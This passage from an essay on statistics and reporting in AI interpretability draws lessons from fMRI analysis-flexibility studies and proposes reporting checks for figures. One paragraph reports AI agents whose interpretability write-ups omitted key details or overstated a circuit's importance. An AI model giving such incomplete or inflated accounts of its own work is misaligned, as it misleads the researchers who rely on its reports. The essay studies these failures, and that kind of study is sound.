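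One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the main result was not significant on the original questionnaire scale but became significant when the researchers dropped two questions they considered unreliable. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the researchers made this one after seeing the data. Choices about data processing therefore matter as much as the choice of test, as *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) emphasizes.

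The problem is smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise, and more data helps. But even with unlimited text, choosing a different layer or text collection can change the result, because it changes what the researcher is measuring.

### 34,560 maps of one experiment

Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, measured how much analysis choices can change an fMRI result, using data from 13 people who had to respond on some trials and hold back on others. Carp varied ten analysis steps, such as how much to blur the images, with two to four options for each. All combinations gave 6,912 pipelines, and applying each of five corrections for multiple tests to every pipeline gave 34,560 maps of the same comparison.

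The share of the brain that was significant ranged from 0% to 26.3% across the maps, with a median of 4.6%. Much of the difference came from the correction. The median was 12.8% with the most lenient correction and 0.16% with the strictest, although all five corrections aimed at a 5% error rate of some kind. The strongest activation in the right hemisphere appeared in 534 different places. No voxel was significant in every map, but 90.3% were significant in at least one.

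The 90.3% figure reflects what a determined researcher could find and does not measure usual practice. Carp noted that flexible analysis raises the false positive rate only if researchers report their results selectively, and knew of no evidence that fMRI researchers did. Some results were also stable across the maps. The most consistent voxels in each of three regions were significant in at least 77% of them, which largely supports the original study's conclusions.

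### Seventy teams and one dataset

Carp's pipelines may not match the ones researchers use. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams analysed the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its normal methods to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams used the same pipeline.

For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams reported a significant result, while only 5.7% did for three others. The remaining five were less clear, with 21.4% to 37.1% of teams reporting a significant result. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority (the maximum possible is 50%).

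The teams found fewer positive results than researchers had expected. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, fewer than a third of the teams found a significant effect. In prediction markets where traders bet on this share, team members forecast 60% on average and outsiders forecast 69%.

The teams agreed more in their complete statistical maps than in their conclusions. The median overlap between two teams' thresholded maps ranged from 0.00 to 0.06 across hypotheses, counting only voxels that at least one team had marked as active. The average correlation between complete maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, and from 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps.

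The original paper reported these correlations, but many people cited it only as evidence of disagreement. *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them* (2023), and later Taylor and colleagues, redrew the maps with transparent thresholding. Most teams had found a similar pattern at different strengths.

Taylor and colleagues therefore blame most of the apparent disagreement on opaque thresholding. This is right for most teams, but standardizing the cutoff would not have fixed the problem. The verdicts still varied about as much when the organizers applied one cutoff and one definition of each region to every team's map. Some maps also differed in more serious ways than strength. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to the majority's. In four of these cases, this happened because the team's model had not properly separated the response to possible gains from the response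 to the task as a whole.

### A multiverse of 36 results

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many combinations of defensible settings and report all the results. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, explain that the method assumes every included pipeline is suitable, so the aim is not to find the correct one.

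A small multiverse makes it easier to see which setting matters. The 70 teams differed in so many ways at once that it was hard to isolate the effect of any one choice. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) varied only four settings, using two software packages, two amounts of blurring, three ways of adjusting for head movement and two models of the blood response. They ran the resulting 24 pipelines on scans of 1,080 people and shared the complete maps.

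An interpretability researcher could do the same for the claim that a language model has a latent for favourable reviews. Suppose SAEs are available for three layers, with two dictionary sizes each. In each of the six dictionaries, the researcher uses one set of film reviews to choose the latent that best separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, then uses new reviews to measure how much more often that latent fires on favourable reviews than on unfavourable ones.

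There are two text collections, film reviews and product reviews, and three definitions of firing: any activation above zero, above 10% of the latent's maximum, or above 50%. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 results. Here are some invented ones, in percentage points:

| Layer | Latents in dictionary | Film, >0 | Film, >10% | Film, >50% | Product, >0 | Product, >10% | Product, >50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
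| 10 | 16,384 | 14 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 65,536 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 12 | 16,384 | 22 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 65,536 | 19 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 14 | 65,536 | 17 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

A figure with only the best result would show a difference of 22 points. The median of all 36 results is 5 points, but it is not very informative either, because adding a second collection of film reviews would raise it. Reporting the collections separately is more useful. The median is 12.5 points for film reviews, where every result is positive, and 2 points for product reviews. The results support a caption about favourable film reviews, but not one about favourable reviews in general.

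The 36 results are not 36 confirmations. They come from only six latents, and the three definitions of firing reuse the same activations. Suppose the results have an average z-score of 1.5. The usual way of combining independent z-scores multiplies this average by √36, giving 9, which would be overwhelming evidence. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues allow for correlation between the results. If every pair of K results has a correlation of ρ, one of their methods gives

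combined z = average z / √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

With a correlation of 0.8, the combined z-score is only 1.67, and the p-value is about 0.09. A permutation test on the median of all 36 results avoids estimating the correlation.

Researchers can also bias a report through their choice of settings, for example by leaving out product reviews after seeing poor results on them. They should therefore list the settings before looking at the results.

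### What researchers could adopt

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before running the analysis. It suits confirmatory claims, where the researcher already knows what to test. It would not have made the 70 teams agree, because each could have registered a different pipeline. It is also hard to enforce in interpretability, since anyone can quickly run a public model and then register the result as a prediction. A registered plan is more convincing if the test uses prompts that someone else writes afterwards, or a model not yet released.

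Sharing complete results is easier. A file with an effect size and a p-value for each of the 73,728 latents in Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary would be about 0.6 megabytes. Like an unthresholded brain map, it would let readers apply their own cutoff.

Raw activations take more space. At two bytes per number, one layer of Gemma-2-2B produces about 4.6 gigabytes per million tokens, and all 26 layers produce about 120. Sharing the code and prompts may be enough for an open model, because others can recompute the activations. Outsiders may have no way to check a figure from a closed model unless the raw activations are shared.

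Showing randomly chosen examples takes almost no effort. If researchers need the strongest examples to explain an idea, they can show a random set beside them and print the random seed so that readers can check the draw.

Researchers should also state how many layers, features, prompts and settings they examined, including those they abandoned. Carp recommended describing every pipeline used or certifying that there was only one. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values said that readers need to know how many analyses researchers ran, and which ones. Gelman (2016) agreed but considered this insufficient, because a count leaves out the analyses that researchers would have run on different data. In the example with long reviews, researchers could truthfully report a single analysis, but repeating the chosen test on new reviews would expose the error.

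### A reporting workflow and its limits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader set of reporting steps:

1. Define the behaviour and inputs to be explained, the questions the explanation should answer, the type of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report the error of the chosen explanation.
3. Work out whether other explanations fit equally well and, if so, report the whole group.
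4. Estimate how much the result varies with the data, random seeds and analysis choices.
5. Compare the result with null baselines.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

The error in the second step is an average over questions:

error = average of D(the network's answer, the explanation's answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a circuit diagram, each question might ask what the model would output if a particular component were switched off, with D equal to 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A diagram that is wrong about 12 of 100 such interventions has an error of 0.12.

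The team accepts that researchers can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, though readers will at least see the choice. It also accepts that if several circuits fit equally well, the steps will reveal the ambiguity but not resolve it. Papers need not use the formal notation, but the team wants every paper to report its nulls, uncertainty and scope.

Resampling usually takes little compute because it can reuse stored activations. Most null baselines also take little compute, except those that require new SAEs.

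The steps do not apply to exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. They also exclude studies of what people understand from an explanation and systems that cannot be modelled with a fixed distribution of inputs. The exemption for exploration is sensible because requiring a formal test for every plot would discourage people from looking at their data. But someone else can easily cite an exploratory figure as evidence. A caption such as "exploratory: chosen by eye from 200 latents" would make this less likely.

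### Whether statistics is the right remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and cross-validated SAEs, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to some researchers' view that interpretability mainly needs better methods.

That is only partly convincing. On Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, the TopK design recovered far more of the true features than the other three SAE designs did, and no correction for multiple tests could have improved the weaker dictionaries. But statistics helped reveal the difference, because only a comparison with known features clearly set the designs apart. Researchers need better methods to get better explanations, as well as statistics to tell whether a new method is better.

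Others would judge an explanation by its usefulness. If steering a latent reliably corrects a model's mistakes, it may not matter whether the latent's label is exactly right. Some impressive results fail this standard. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) concludes from tests on medical cases that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors, despite near-perfect internal representations. A figure showing only probe accuracy would have given the opposite impression.

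Researchers who take the pragmatic view and ask about usefulness still need statistics, because measurements of usefulness can also mislead. Suppose steering corrects 30 wrong answers but spoils 25 right ones. A bar chart of only the corrected answers would look encouraging, but McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.6, so there is little evidence of any benefit. *Interpretability without actionability* used this test to compare interventions and reported confidence intervals for its main measures.

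### What current papers report

Direct evidence on reporting habits is limited. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability projects by running their code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as conclusions that didn't match the evidence. Missing statistical significance was the most common problem in the consistency checks.

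These rates probably overestimate those for published papers, because two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, some failures were technical problems such as missing software packages, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. The individual cases are more informative. One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the omission made the result look worse, but readers could not have known that. Another agent claimed that a circuit was important even though removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

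Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers they read had a dedicated section on these assumptions or what they considered a falsifiability test, though six partly discussed their assumptions. They picked the papers deliberately, so the counts can't be used to estimate rates across the field. Raters found no dedicated assumptions section in a second sample of 30 papers, but this adds little because they saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles, not the main text where such a section would appear.

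Neither study counts how often papers correct for multiple tests or state how many features they examined, so their results cannot be compared with those of the fMRI surveys. Some submission checklists already include a question about error bars and statistical significance. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), for example, answers yes and describes its standard errors and confidence intervals. That question does not cover experiments the researchers left out of the paper.

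Checks before publication also miss disagreements that appear later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. It calls for guidelines that the community develops through continuous, collaborative review. Such a process could give researchers somewhere to publish a failed replication or a missing baseline that is too small for its own paper.

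### What to print beside a figure

A caption has little room, so each display choice below has one cheap check and one short entry to print:

| Display choice | Error it invites | Cheapest check | Number to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour everything that passes a significance cutoff | Chance results look like findings | Correct for the number of tests | Number of tests |
| Filter features before analysis | A result for a few features seems to describe the whole dictionary | Repeat the analysis on a random sample of all features | Share of the dictionary kept |
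| Show the top-ranked features | Selection exaggerates their effects | Measure them again on new data | Effect on new data |
| Show the best layer | A lucky peak, or information already in the input, looks like learned computation | Plot every layer beside a randomized network | Number of layers tried |
| List the strongest examples | The label fits only the strongest activations | Add random examples from every activation level | Share of random activating examples that fit the label |
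| Scale each heat map separately | Weak maps look as strong as others | Redraw all maps on one scale | Maximum value of each map |
| Hide values below a cutoff | Weak results look like zero | Fade them instead | Share of values hidden |
| Fit two-dimensional axes to labels | Noise separates into groups | Plot points left out of the fit | Gap between groups for those points |
| Draw a t-SNE or UMAP map | Clusters depend on the settings or the run | Redraw with other settings and seeds | Share of runs that show the clusters |
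| Prune a circuit diagram | A different cutoff tells a different story | Redraw with a stricter and a looser cutoff | Share of the behaviour the final diagram explains |
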